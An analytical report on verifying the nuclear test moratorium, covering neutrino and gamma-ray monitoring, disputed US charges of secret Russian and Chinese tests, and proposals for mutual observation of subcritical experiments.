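Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock and steel almost unhindered, so a detector could in principle check an explosion without being near the vessel. The radioactive fragments left by fission emit about 10²⁴ neutrinos per kiloton of yield as they decay, while a chemical explosion emits none. *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (Benevides Rodrigues, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large a detector would have to be to show that an explosion had little or no fission in it.

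The detector would be a large mass of water, plastic or liquid scintillator, all rich in hydrogen. Very occasionally, a neutrino strikes a hydrogen nucleus and turns it into a neutron and a positron, the positively charged counterpart of an electron. The positron produces a flash of light, and a second signal follows when another nucleus captures the neutron. This pair of signals helps distinguish neutrinos from background radiation. Physicists have long used the reaction to study reactors, but nobody has observed neutrinos from a nuclear explosion.

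The proposed test relies on the detector recording nothing. Inspectors would know when the explosion happened and would examine only the next ten seconds, which is long enough to catch nearly half of the signal but short enough that a background event is unlikely. If an explosion of a given fission yield would produce λ detections on average in that time, the probability of recording none is e^(−λ), or about 5 per cent for λ = 3. Recording nothing in the ten seconds therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, any yield that would produce an average of three or more detections. The expected number of detections is proportional to the yield and the detector's mass, and falls with the square of the distance from the explosion.

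| Total yield of the explosion | What an empty record would show | Detector mass | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tons | Not entirely fission | 10 tons | 20 metres |
| 10 tons | At most 1 per cent fission | A few thousand tons | 10 metres |
| 10 tons | Not entirely fission | 10,000 tons | Hundreds of metres |
| 1,000 tons | Not entirely fission | 2 tons | 100 metres |
| 1,000 tons | Not entirely fission | 10,000 tons | A few kilometres |

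The mass in the second row looks too high. Moving the 10-ton detector from 20 metres to 10 would quadruple its signal, so by simple scaling about 250 tons should be enough to set the 1 per cent limit. But all the figures assume that the detector records 90 per cent of the neutrino reactions inside it. Several existing instruments have exceeded 50 per cent, and at 50 per cent the masses would have to be nearly twice as large.

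Such a detector could be useful for large chemical explosions in Nevada, some of which have used about ten tons of explosive. It could protect secret details by staying completely separate from the experiment. But "not entirely fission" is a weak assurance, because the small detector in the first row would usually record nothing even if nine tons of a ten-ton explosion were chemical and one ton was nuclear.

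Neutrino detection does not work for subcritical experiments. Benevides Rodrigues and colleagues find that ruling out even 1 kilogram of fission yield would take a detector of about 500,000 tons. Hyper-Kamiokande, the largest suitable detector under construction, will have less than 200,000. A detector cannot overlap with the explosion, so a bigger detector's centre has to be further away. Once a detector is as close as possible, doubling its dimensions gives it eight times the mass but only twice the signal. By that reasoning, ruling out 1 gram would take a cube of water about 80 kilometres on each side.

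### A yield limit that inspectors could check

Gamma-ray and neutrino detectors both measure how much fission took place, but the zero-yield standard depends on whether the experiment went critical. The yield is enough to determine this only when it exceeds the equivalent of a few tens of grams of TNT. Below that, inspectors could narrow down the possible values of α if the host state also disclosed the strength of its neutron source and the timing of the implosion. However, they would be relying on information from the state they were checking, and they might still be unable to reach a firm conclusion.

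De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the rule about criticality with a limit on yield, and discuss a figure of around 1 gram of TNT. Planned American subcritical experiments would release about a ten-thousandth of that, so they could continue. In the simulations the model also worked well around 1 gram, although its error rate was higher when the vessel was thick or the measurement came a year after the test. The main argument for the change is that governments can accuse one another of breaking the present rule and no one can settle the dispute. A limit that inspectors could check might restrain testing more, even if it were slightly less strict than the present rule.

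The obvious objection is that a limit would make small nuclear explosions legal. As with the thresholds proposed in the 1990s, a state would gain a right to test up to the limit, in this case with supercritical experiments below 1 gram. Non-nuclear states, which gave up nuclear explosions altogether, would have good reason to object. Weapons laboratories could also press for a higher limit.

A yield limit also only loosely restricts what designers can learn. In the hypothetical experiment described earlier, which lasted one microsecond and began at 1,000 fissions per microsecond, α could reach about 36 per microsecond under a 1-kilogram limit. Lowering the limit a thousandfold, to 1 gram, would reduce that maximum only to about 29, whereas the present standard keeps α below zero.

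The researchers accept part of this criticism. They are fairly confident that a 1-gram limit would make these tests useless to a newcomer designing a warhead, but do not know how much it would restrain established nuclear powers modernising their arsenals. A limit in the milligram range would be stricter but harder to verify.

States could get some of the benefit without legalising any supercritical experiments. They could keep the ban and agree that a measured yield above a certain figure, perhaps 100 grams, counts as proof of a violation. A lower yield would prove neither violation nor compliance. The smallest supercritical tests would still be forbidden, but they would be as hard to detect as they are now.

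## The accusations over Novaya Zemlya, Nevada and Lop Nur

Distant stations record almost nothing from the smallest nuclear tests, so governments that suspect one another must rely on satellite pictures, secret intelligence and the occasional faint tremor. The United States has publicly accused Russia of secret tests since 2019 and China since late 2025. Both deny it. China also says the United States invented the charge to justify American tests, and Russia accuses the United States of preparing to abandon its own testing moratorium.

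### Novaya Zemlya

On 16 August 1997, seismometers in northern Europe recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya. American satellites had shown activity at the test site that summer, and officials in Washington suspected a nuclear explosion. Russia said it had been an earthquake. Seismologists who compared records from more stations placed the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site. In November, a panel of outside experts told the CIA that the event had not been nuclear.

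The location cleared Russia of that charge but did not explain the activity at the site. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia reportedly began subcritical experiments in 1998. Preparations for one look much like preparations for a small nuclear test. The officials had linked the activity to the tremor, but the two turned out to be unrelated.

The present charge against Russia dates from 29 May 2019. Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, then director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told an audience in Washington that Russia was "probably not adhering" to its moratorium "in a manner consistent with the zero-yield standard", as de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues quote him. When a listener pressed him, he said only that Russia had the capability to conduct such tests. Two weeks later his agency stated that Russian tests had produced a nuclear yield, but it published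 no evidence.

Moscow categorically denied the charge. According to TASS's *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests*, the CTBTO confirmed that Russia was keeping to its moratorium. But the CTBTO's stations cannot detect yields of a few grams or kilograms, so it could not have ruled out tests that small. On 26 June the CTBTO (2019) published a statement by its Group of Eminent Persons, who insisted that all signatories share the zero-yield understanding of the treaty, but the group cannot speak for Russian weapons laboratories. A 2016 joint statement by the five nuclear powers repeated the treaty's words about nuclear explosions without defining the term.

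In 2020 the State Department included the charge in its annual report on arms control compliance. It wrote that some Russian activities since 1996 had "demonstrated a failure to adhere to the U.S. zero-yield standard", but kept the evidence secret. The department was vaguer about China, writing that a lack of transparency at the Lop Nur test site raised concerns. This led to headlines such as Reuters' *China may have conducted banned nuclear test blasts, US says*, although the department offered no evidence of any test.

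The department has made the charge against Russia consistently, as Rodgers and Bermudez note in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. It repeated the charge in April 2025, after a change of government, but did not mention Chinese nuclear explosions, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. The department does not appear to have published a 2026 edition. The fullest recent American statement is DiNanno's *Statement by U.S. Under Secretary of State* (2026), a speech to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva.

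| State Department text | On Russia | On China |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 report | Some activities since 1996 failed to meet the US zero-yield standard | Lack of transparency at Lop Nur raises concerns |
| April 2025 report | Same charge as before | No mention of nuclear explosions |
| DiNanno's speech, February 2026 | Supercritical tests, in breach of the moratorium | Nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020 |

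The 2020 accusation is worded in terms of an explicitly American standard, so a Russian official who believed the treaty allowed a few grams of yield could deny a violation in good faith. The word "supercritical" ties the charge to a physical fact, but nobody outside the Russian programme can check that fact.

### Nevada

The United States began its subcritical experiments in July 1997, a month before the Kara Sea event. Russia was in a weak position to call them illegal, because the United States had announced the plan before the treaty existed and Russia reportedly started its own experiments a year later.

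Russian officials now accuse the United States of bad faith and of moving towards new tests. When Tonga ratified the treaty in July 2026, Maria Zakharova, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, blamed Washington for keeping it out of force. According to Kommersant, she said that the United States helps draft agreements, refuses to be bound by them, and then demands that others follow them strictly. She called American talk of renewed testing an "open challenge" to everyone who supports the treaty. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, told TASS that Moscow was watching American actions closely and that an end to the US moratorium would very probably set off a domino effect.

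Neither official alleges that an experiment in Nevada became supercritical. Putin had likewise told parliament in February 2023 that some people in Washington were thinking about nuclear tests and that Russia would test only if the United States did. Russia is therefore complaining about American preparation and intent, whereas the United States accuses Russia of having already carried out tests.

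The United States has run its own network for detecting nuclear explosions since the middle of the last century and is now improving it. Kommersant suspects that Washington could use this network to announce a suspicious event abroad without support from the international stations, and then claim that another country had resumed testing first.

Russia would also have some grounds to complain about secrecy. ExchangeMonitor's *Trump* (2025) reports that test-site officials said in December 2024 that the next subcritical experiment would take place in April 2025, but the acting head of NNSA later would not say whether it had. NNSA relies on its own measurements when it says that none of its announced experiments went supercritical, and its crews entomb the vessels before any foreign inspector could examine them. A Russian analyst who applied the State Department's reasoning about Lop Nur to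 Nevada would find new construction, an unconfirmed experiment, and no way to rule out a small violation.

The same analyst would also find fairly good evidence of American compliance in the spending on ZEUS and Scorpius, which Congress's auditors publish. A government willing to run supercritical tests would have less reason to buy such machines. Russia has published nothing similar about its own programme.

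### The order to test "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had instructed the "Department of War" to immediately start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". It was unclear what he meant. In the podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Energy Department is responsible for nuclear explosive tests, while the Defense Department tests missiles. Russia had just announced trials of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Neither trial involved a nuclear explosion, so Trump might have been calling for tests of delivery systems, although the United States already tests its missiles regularly.

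His officials did not clear this up. Vice President JD Vance said that the arsenal worked but that the government had to keep checking it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "resuming testing" and said he would work with the Energy Department. Energy Secretary Chris Wright was more specific, telling Fox News that the tests under discussion were "not nuclear explosions" but "noncritical" ones, which would check the other parts of a weapon. He said people in Nevada need not worry about a mushroom cloud.

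Trump then gave CBS a different account. He said that Russia and China were testing secretly and that he did not want the United States to be the only country that didn't test. When the interviewer, Norah O'Donnell, objected that Russia had tested only delivery systems, he repeated the claim.

Putin replied that Russia would keep to its obligations under the test ban until another country tested, according to TASS. Kommersant reports a narrower warning, that Russia would answer a full-scale American test with one of its own, and adds that the Defence Ministry and the state nuclear company Rosatom were told to ready Novaya Zemlya just in case. At a Security Council meeting on 5 November, however, Putin asked ministries and intelligence services only for proposals on whether to begin preparing for tests. Ryabkov said that Russia would resume testing only if Washington did so first, according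 to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026).

The American explanation changed in February 2026, when DiNanno told the Geneva conference that "an equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese tests that had produced a nuclear yield. This is hard to reconcile with Wright's account, because subcritical experiments would not put the United States on an equal footing with countries it accuses of conducting supercritical ones. Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control and nonproliferation, indicated that the United States was ready to conduct low-yield tests, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026). Wright told the Senate in May that there was still no technical need for explosive testing. Kommersant concluded in September that the White House had yet to make its position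 clear.

Washington says that Russia is already conducting nuclear tests and that it will match them, while Moscow says it will test only after Washington does. If Russia considers its smallest experiments legal, each government could resume testing in the belief that the other had started it. Robert Floyd of the CTBTO warned in April that a test by any state would lead others to follow, in a spiral that might never stop.

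### Lop Nur, 22 June 2020

DiNanno made his charge against China on 6 February 2026, the day after New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired. He said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had used decoupling to hide its activities. He dated one "yield producing" test to 22 June 2020 but gave neither its size nor any evidence. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) cites a former senior official who said that the US government had declassified information about that test.

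On 17 February, Yeaw said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles (720 kilometres) from Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event (Brumfiel, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, but would not estimate its yield or say whether the government had any other intelligence. Six days later in Geneva, he called it a "probable explosion" and said that the signals were not typical of mining (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). He based this on comparisons with past earthquakes and explosions.

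The CTBTO could not confirm the claim. On the day of DiNanno's speech, Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, said that the network had detected no event on 22 June consistent with a nuclear test explosion, and that later analysis had not changed this. He put the network's threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT. That is well above the 90 tons at which the network should usually detect an ordinary explosion in Asia, perhaps because identifying an event takes clearer signals than noticing one.

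Floyd (2026) added on 17 February that the network had recorded two very small events near the test site, 12 seconds apart, at 09:18 UTC. They were far too weak for anyone to determine their cause with confidence from these data alone. His coordinates place them about 60 kilometres apart, though locations based on weak signals can be inaccurate. Yeaw described a single explosion, which does not explain the second event.

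The size of the tremor fits the American account. By the National Research Council's formula, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a yield of about 20 tons for an ordinary explosion in hard rock. If a cavity had weakened the waves by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would be 400 to 800 tons. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, gave Brumfiel similar figures. But the calculation assumes a nuclear explosion and that China had dug a suitable cavity. Without those assumptions, the same signal could come from 20 tons of chemical explosive or a very small earthquake.

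Dando agreed that the ratio of different seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he thought a natural event was still possible. "We can't really confirm or deny" a nuclear test, he said.

Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data for events that its standard processing had missed. His method helps to detect weak signals by comparing new records with the waveforms of known events nearby. In a region roughly 750 kilometres across, he found 30 events in three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Their timing suggested that most came from mining and other industry, and he identified none as a nuclear test. The search was automatic and no analyst has reviewed the results, but it shows how many small events occur around Lop Nur on an ordinary day.

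The network's reviewed bulletin lists only one event in that region on 22 June, a magnitude 3.87 tremor at 10:38. This is apparently the tremor that Rodgers and Bermudez found in American records, roughly 200 kilometres from the test site and ten kilometres deep. They thought it unlikely to be connected to the site. They also compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They acknowledge that China could have used another part of the site or left no visible trace.

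China rejected the charge from the start. Its Foreign Ministry called the claims "outright lies", according to AFP's *China rejects US claims of secret nuclear tests* (2026). On 11 February Li Song, the Chinese ambassador in Vienna, argued that Floyd's first statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation is groundless, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). Li's argument goes too far, because Floyd had also explained that the network could not reliably detect explosions below 500 tonnes. Li also urged the United States to reaffirm the moratorium. In Geneva his colleague Shen Jian called the charge a pretext for resuming American tests.

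No other government or intelligence service had confirmed the American claim by mid-February, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). PISM is a Polish foreign policy institute, and Poland is an American ally with no obvious reason to protect China.

### Why suspicion persists

An invented example shows why satellite pictures settle so little. Suppose that an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is running secret supercritical tests. New pictures then show digging and truck traffic at its test site. A state that was cheating would show such activity with probability 0.9, but a state that was running only legal experiments would show it with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

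P(cheating | activity) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 0.22

The probability of cheating rises only from 20 to 22 per cent, because legal work explains the activity almost as well as cheating does. Ten independent observations of this strength would raise it to 45 per cent, but ten pictures of the same site are not independent, because one legal programme could account for all the digging, traffic and new buildings in them. An analyst who treated the pictures as independent could therefore overestimate the probability of cheating.

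Now suppose that inspectors can measure the vessel after an experiment, using a method that is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the state has cheated. If the result indicates a violation,

P(cheating | positive result) = (0.22 × 0.95) / (0.22 × 0.95 + 0.78 × 0.05) ≈ 0.84

If the method indicates compliance, the probability of cheating falls to about 1.5 per cent. A finding of cheating leaves more doubt than the method's 95 per cent accuracy suggests. Among 1,000 states in this position, 220 would be cheating, and the method would correctly flag 209 of them. It would also wrongly flag 39 of the 780 that were complying.

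The table repeats the calculation for analysts who start with different opinions.

| Initial probability of cheating | After seeing activity | After a result indicating violation | After a result indicating compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 53% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 22% | 84% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 53% | 96% | 6% |

The three analysts disagree about as much after seeing pictures as they did before. A measurement indicating compliance lowers each analyst's estimate of the probability of a violation to 6 per cent or less. A measurement indicating a violation would still leave the most trusting analyst close to even odds, but a second, independent measurement with the same result would raise that analyst's estimate to 96 per cent.

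Real inspections would be less decisive. A measurement covers a single vessel, and a state could present the vessels from its legal experiments while hiding one from a banned test. The gamma-ray method has reached 95 per cent accuracy only in simulations, and it measures yield rather than criticality.

The tremor of June 2020 is probably stronger evidence than truck traffic, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much stronger. If such a signal were three times as likely after a Chinese test as without one, it would raise the analyst's estimate from 22 per cent to 46. The ratio would be lower if American analysts had searched years of records for anything near Lop Nur that looked like an explosion, since a long enough search is likely to find something. The network identified no test, which is weak evidence in China's favour because the network would probably have missed a decoupled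 test of a few hundred tons.

### Secret evidence, politics and real tests

The United States may have better evidence than it has published. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues speculate that satellites photographed large containment vessels going into the tunnels at Novaya Zemlya. Such images alone would prove little, since subcritical experiments use these vessels too. Intercepted conversations or a source inside the programme could be much more convincing, but a government would be reluctant to reveal either. Yeaw's refusal to discuss other intelligence is consistent with both protecting a source and having nothing more to offer.

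New analysis might explain why the charge against China became firmer so late. Between 2021 and 2023, NNSA set off chemical explosions in Nevada to learn how to recognise concealed nuclear tests. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the results may have helped analysts reinterpret data from 2020.

Domestic politics may also explain the timing. Trump ordered tests first, and DiNanno disclosed the alleged Chinese test three months later, partly to explain the order. He used the same speech to argue for a new arms control agreement that would include China. Analysts had raised similar doubts in 2020, when the first Trump administration was leaving arms control agreements and hinting at new tests. FAS's *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the department for offering little evidence. Political convenience can explain why officials publish a charge, but the charge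 may still be true. Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the administration was seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China, which it would have less reason to do if it only wanted a pretext for testing.

Politics explains the charge against Russia less well. The Biden administration kept the charge even though it formally supported ratifying the test ban, and accusing Russia of a violation made ratification harder to defend. American intelligence agencies therefore probably do believe that Russia has carried out supercritical experiments. They could still be wrong, and Russia could regard such experiments as legal.

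If China conducted a test of several hundred tons, it could not claim to be reading the treaty differently, because a blast of that size is a nuclear explosion by any definition. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace takes the accusation seriously. He told Brumfiel that China has expanded the equipment areas and housing at Lop Nur and dug at least one new tunnel, and that it has reasons to want more data for new warheads. But China would also need new facilities for a growing programme of legal experiments.

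Rodgers and Bermudez also raise the possibility of an accident. In 1957 an American safety test unexpectedly produced a 500-ton yield, and a Chinese experiment might have exceeded its expected yield in the same way. An accident would fit a small tremor at a busy test site, but not DiNanno's claim that China deliberately muffled the explosion, because China would have had no reason to dig a large cavity to muffle a nuclear yield it did not expect.

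## Announcements, visits and proposals for mutual observation

A government accused of secret tests can announce its experiments afterwards, give notice of them in advance, show visitors round the site, or let foreign experts place radiation detectors beside an experiment. The United States has done the first three to some extent, and in June 2023 it offered to allow the detectors. Only instruments can provide evidence about the chain reaction, and no state is known to have let a rival use them at a subcritical experiment.

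### Announcements and advance notice

*U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment* (Kimball, 2024) reports that NNSA announced the experiment on 16 May 2024, two days after it took place. The agency said that the experiment had gone as predicted and had not produced a supercritical chain reaction. Other governments could add it to their count, but they had only NNSA's word for the result. A state that had carried out a forbidden test could publish the same statement or publish nothing.

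The United States has been inconsistent in announcing its experiments. In June 2023 Corey Hinderstein, who ran NNSA's nonproliferation work, told a CTBTO conference in Vienna that the United States was open about its plans and expected to carry out two experiments between October 2023 and September 2024 (*Remarks by NNSA Deputy Administrator for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation Corey Hinderstein*, 2023). NNSA announced only one in that period. It later would not say whether the next, planned for April 2025, had taken place. This silence makes the earlier openness less useful, because foreign analysts can no longer assume that the published list is complete.

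Advance notice lets monitoring stations prepare and lets analysts match a tremor to a declared event. NNSA notifies the CTBTO before large chemical explosions in Nevada, as it did for a series in September 2020, and later publishes data from them. The treaty asks its parties to voluntarily report chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more, but subcritical experiments are far smaller. Notice of a subcritical experiment would establish its date and place, which would help inspectors afterwards, but it would not show what happened inside the vessel.

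### Visitors in the tunnels

In April 2023 NNSA took Robert Floyd of the CTBTO underground to see a zero room. His predecessor, Lassina Zerbo, had visited the site with a group of diplomats in 2016. Thirteen nongovernmental experts followed in November 2023, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA opens doors to Nevada Test Site* (2023). NNSA said the group included people from the Arms Control Association and the Carnegie Endowment. Officials answered their questions about the Cygnus X-ray machines and took them to P Tunnel, where the agency had run an experiment on detecting explosions the month before. Kimball (2024), in *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role*, recalls that on his first visit, in 1994, it was still unclear whether American testing had ended for good.

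Visitors can learn something about what a laboratory is equipped to do. This matters in Nevada because, as Jones and von Hippel point out in *Transparency Measures for Subcritical Experiments Under the CTBT* (1997), the government originally designed the underground complex for hydronuclear tests. In December 2025 the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* argued that hydronuclear tests there would now require significant and costly modifications. An experienced visitor might notice such work. But the host chooses the day and the route, and nobody stands in a zero room during an experiment. Visitors in 2023 could not have told from the equipment whether any of the previous 33 experiments had gone supercritical.

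### Jill Hruby's offer

Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, went further at the Vienna conference. In *Remarks by NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby at the CTBT* (Hruby, 2023), she said that the United States was open to "reciprocal observation with radiation detection equipment at each other's subcritical experiments" and would host foreign researchers who wanted to develop monitoring methods. NNSA was considering live video, and in the long term it hoped to let observers follow an experiment from a control room and keep track of their own detectors. She named Russia and China as the partners she wanted.

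Hruby's offer was vague. She mentioned "several well-considered technical ideas" but described none of them and proposed no date for talks. By mid-October 2023 the United States had still not sent a written proposal, and neither Russia nor China had accepted or rejected the idea, according to de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues. Reaching Critical Will's *Civil society statement to the 13th Article XIV conference* had urged states with active test sites to take up the idea. Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty that November. Kimball reported that officials from the three countries had held no technical talks on the subject by June 2024.

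The 2023 offer seems dormant for now. Hruby left office in January 2025, and NNSA does not appear to have renewed or withdrawn the offer since. In December 2025 the Arms Control Association attributed it to a "former administrator", though it also noted that the national laboratories had been studying methods for possible use in Nevada. The politics had changed by then, and on 31 October 2025 the United States had cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the test ban and the moratorium. By October 2026, according to Atwood and Winkie, the United States was seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China, which might revive the idea.

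### Detectors beside the experiment

Outside experts had been asking for measurements since the 1990s. When Jones and von Hippel wrote in 1997, the Energy Department had not agreed to release any physical data showing that its experiments were subcritical. They calculated what foreign detectors could record two metres from the device. Detectors on the surface would be useless, because the tunnels are 300 metres down and every 10 centimetres of rock stops nearly two-thirds of the radiation.

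| Experiment | Energy released (TNT) | Neutrons per square centimetre at 2 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Subcritical, each fission causing 0.8 more | 2.3 billionths of a gram | 1.2 |
| Held exactly at criticality for a microsecond | 0.09 millionths of a gram | 38 |
| Fusion gas imploded without plutonium | 6 milligrams | 9.2 million |
| Hydronuclear test at the old US limit | 1.8 kilograms | About 600 billion |

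The second row is a deliberately high upper limit, because a real device would pass its peak much faster. Even so, the hydronuclear test would send about 16 billion times as many neutrons to the detector.

A host could try to hide this by shielding the device. Jones and von Hippel modelled shields up to 50 centimetres thick and found that none came close to reducing the signal ten-billionfold. A layered shield might weaken the signal from the 1.8-kilogram test by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, which would make it resemble the signal from the fusion experiment in the third row. Inspectors could still distinguish the two experiments by looking for fission products afterwards, because fusion alone leaves none.

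The host might also cut the detector's power, feed it a false signal, move it, or blow it up just before the experiment. Jones and von Hippel suggest a battery-powered recorder to log interruptions, a test pulse down the cable about ten times a second, and a rigid pipe to hold the cable and detector in place. Inspectors could also leave samples of metal foil beside the device and collect them later. Jones and von Hippel conclude that a violation of a gram or more would be difficult to hide, but that the smallest forbidden experiments might escape detection.

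The figures assume a commercial neutron source. Planned American experiments would produce around 10 billion fissions, several hundred times the number in the second row, and would still be legal. Inspectors would therefore need to know the strength of the host's source to judge a reading.

A different measurement would depend less on the source. According to Kimball, Marvin Adams, who ran NNSA's weapons programmes, said in November 2023 that the most reliable check would be to look for a very rapid fall in neutrons and gamma rays. The speed of that fall gives the growth rate α, so this method tests the zero-yield standard itself. *Real-time Verification of Very Low-yield Tests With Prompt Gamma-rays Spectrometry* (de Troullioud de Lanversin and Fichtlscherer, 2024) also proposes measuring gamma rays during the experiment. Unfortunately, α is also what American designers are building ZEUS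 to measure. A rival who saw the full curve would learn how close the device had come to criticality, and might infer something about the design.

### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

In the 1980s the Reagan administration charged that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests agreed in 1974. The charge depended on how analysts converted distant seismic readings into yields, and many seismologists disputed the conversion. So in 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure one nuclear explosion at close range on its territory. The American test, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August, and the Soviet test, Shagan, at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both had planned yields of 100 to 150 kilotons.

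The American team used a method called CORRTEX. Workers lowered an electrical cable into a hole close to the device. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed more and more of the cable. Pulses sent down the cable bounced back from the crushed end, so their timing showed how fast the shock was moving. A faster shock meant a higher yield. Soviet scientists used a similar method in Nevada. The two sides also exchanged seismic records, which let seismologists compare distant readings with yields measured at the test site.

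The experiment helped negotiators finish new verification rules in 1990, and both countries then ratified the cap. Each gained the right to measure the other's tests on site if the planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and to inspect the site and take rock samples if it was above 35 kilotons. To protect secrets, the host could fit a device that interrupted the cable's signal when it might have carried information about the weapon. The treaty took effect in December 1990, two months after the last Soviet test, so American scientists never used these rights at a Soviet explosion.

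The precedent is encouraging because rival weapons laboratories agreed to put foreign instruments near a live nuclear device. But both governments accepted the same 150-kiloton limit and wanted to ratify the treaty, and they measured only explosions that the host had declared. The cable method would be useless for a subcritical experiment, which releases less than a quadrillionth as much energy as those explosions.

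### Following a vessel from the entrance to the inspection

De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues propose a procedure for checking experiments afterwards, through the gamma rays from the debris. It has five parts:

1. The host announces every contained underground experiment.
2. Monitors watch the tunnels and shafts through which vessels or plutonium could enter.
3. Inspectors mark each vessel so that they can recognise it later. They could use a coating of reflective particles, whose random pattern is hard to copy, or record the natural pattern of the steel.
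4. Seismic stations at the site detect and locate each explosion.
5. The host keeps the vessel accessible until inspectors have measured it, and only then buries it.

The CTBTO's inspectors could do most of this remotely. They could also check the parts against one another. If the seismometers record four explosions and the host presents three vessels, inspectors would know to ask about the fourth. The host might reply that the fourth was a chemical explosion without plutonium, so it would have to declare explosions of that kind as well.

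American crews entomb their vessels underground, so the United States would have to start keeping them accessible, which takes space and requires guarding the plutonium inside. The burden looks manageable because Hruby expected only about three experiments a year by the end of the decade. If inspectors measured each vessel within a year, no more than about three would be waiting at once. Vessels already buried are a bigger problem because nobody has tracked them. The procedure could build confidence in future experiments, but it could not settle whether Russia has tested since 1996.

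Inspectors would also want the host to declare some details of each experiment. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues found in their 2026 simulations that knowing the date improved estimates of the lowest yields, while knowing the mass of plutonium improved estimates of the highest. Knowing the vessel's thickness made no clear difference. A false declaration would leave inspectors worse off than no declaration. They could check the date against the seismic record, but they would have no equally simple way to check the mass of plutonium.

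### Undeclared experiments and design secrets

The procedure covers only the tunnels that inspectors watch. A state could dig another tunnel, or use a vessel in a building far from the test site. Nuclear safeguards once had the same weakness. Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency inspected only declared facilities, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. A new protocol in 1997 widened the agency's access to undeclared sites. The test ban's equivalent, the on-site inspection, will not be available until the treaty enters into force. Monitoring the known tunnels would still make cheating harder, because the state would have to build and hide a second facility.

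Design secrets are harder to deal with. A gamma-ray spectrum can show the composition of the plutonium, and a state may also regard the exact yield as secret. De Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and von Hippel (2021) argue in *Onsite Verification Of The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban At Very Low Yields* that a subcritical experiment produces so few fissions that their traces might be undetectable against the background, so a compliant host would reveal little about its yield. The plutonium's own gamma rays would remain, however.

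The usual remedy is a sealed instrument that analyses the spectrum internally and displays only "above" or "below" an agreed limit. Inspectors would worry that an instrument built by the host might be rigged to always show "below", and the host would worry that one built by foreigners stored the full spectrum. The two sides could build the instrument together and take apart random copies to check them, but that would require years of technical cooperation, and there is none at present.

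### Accepting, refusing and opening alone

A compliant Russia would have good reasons to accept mutual observation. A clean measurement would weaken the American charge, and Russian scientists would gain access to Nevada in return. But Russia could also have good reasons to refuse. Washington wants it to open its most secret test site under a treaty that the United States has never ratified. If Russian officials regard a few grams of fission yield as legal, observation would turn a private legal disagreement into a public finding of guilt. China, which has a smaller arsenal and has conducted fewer tests, may see secrecy as part of its protection. Any host would also run some risk that a measurement would wrongly indicate a violation.

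Refusal is therefore weak evidence of cheating. If a cheating state would always refuse and a compliant one would refuse nine times out of ten, a refusal would raise an analyst's estimate of the probability of cheating from 20 per cent to only about 22 per cent.

The United States could still open its site without waiting for the others. It might invite the CTBTO or a few non-nuclear states to measure a vessel with a sealed instrument. Researchers have tested this method only in simulations, and a visit would let them try it on a real vessel. The trial would be limited, because a legal experiment might leave too little signal to show how well the method measures a violation. The visit would also answer the complaint that Washington asks others for proof while offering only assurances.

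Washington would learn nothing about Novaya Zemlya or Lop Nur from any of this, and a single clean vessel chosen by the host would not convince a determined sceptic in Moscow. Unilateral US openness is worthwhile if it reveals no design information, mainly because it would make a later request for reciprocity more credible. The easiest step, which requires no instruments, is for NNSA to say whether the experiment it had planned for April 2025 took place.

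## Warhead life extension and the question of new capabilities

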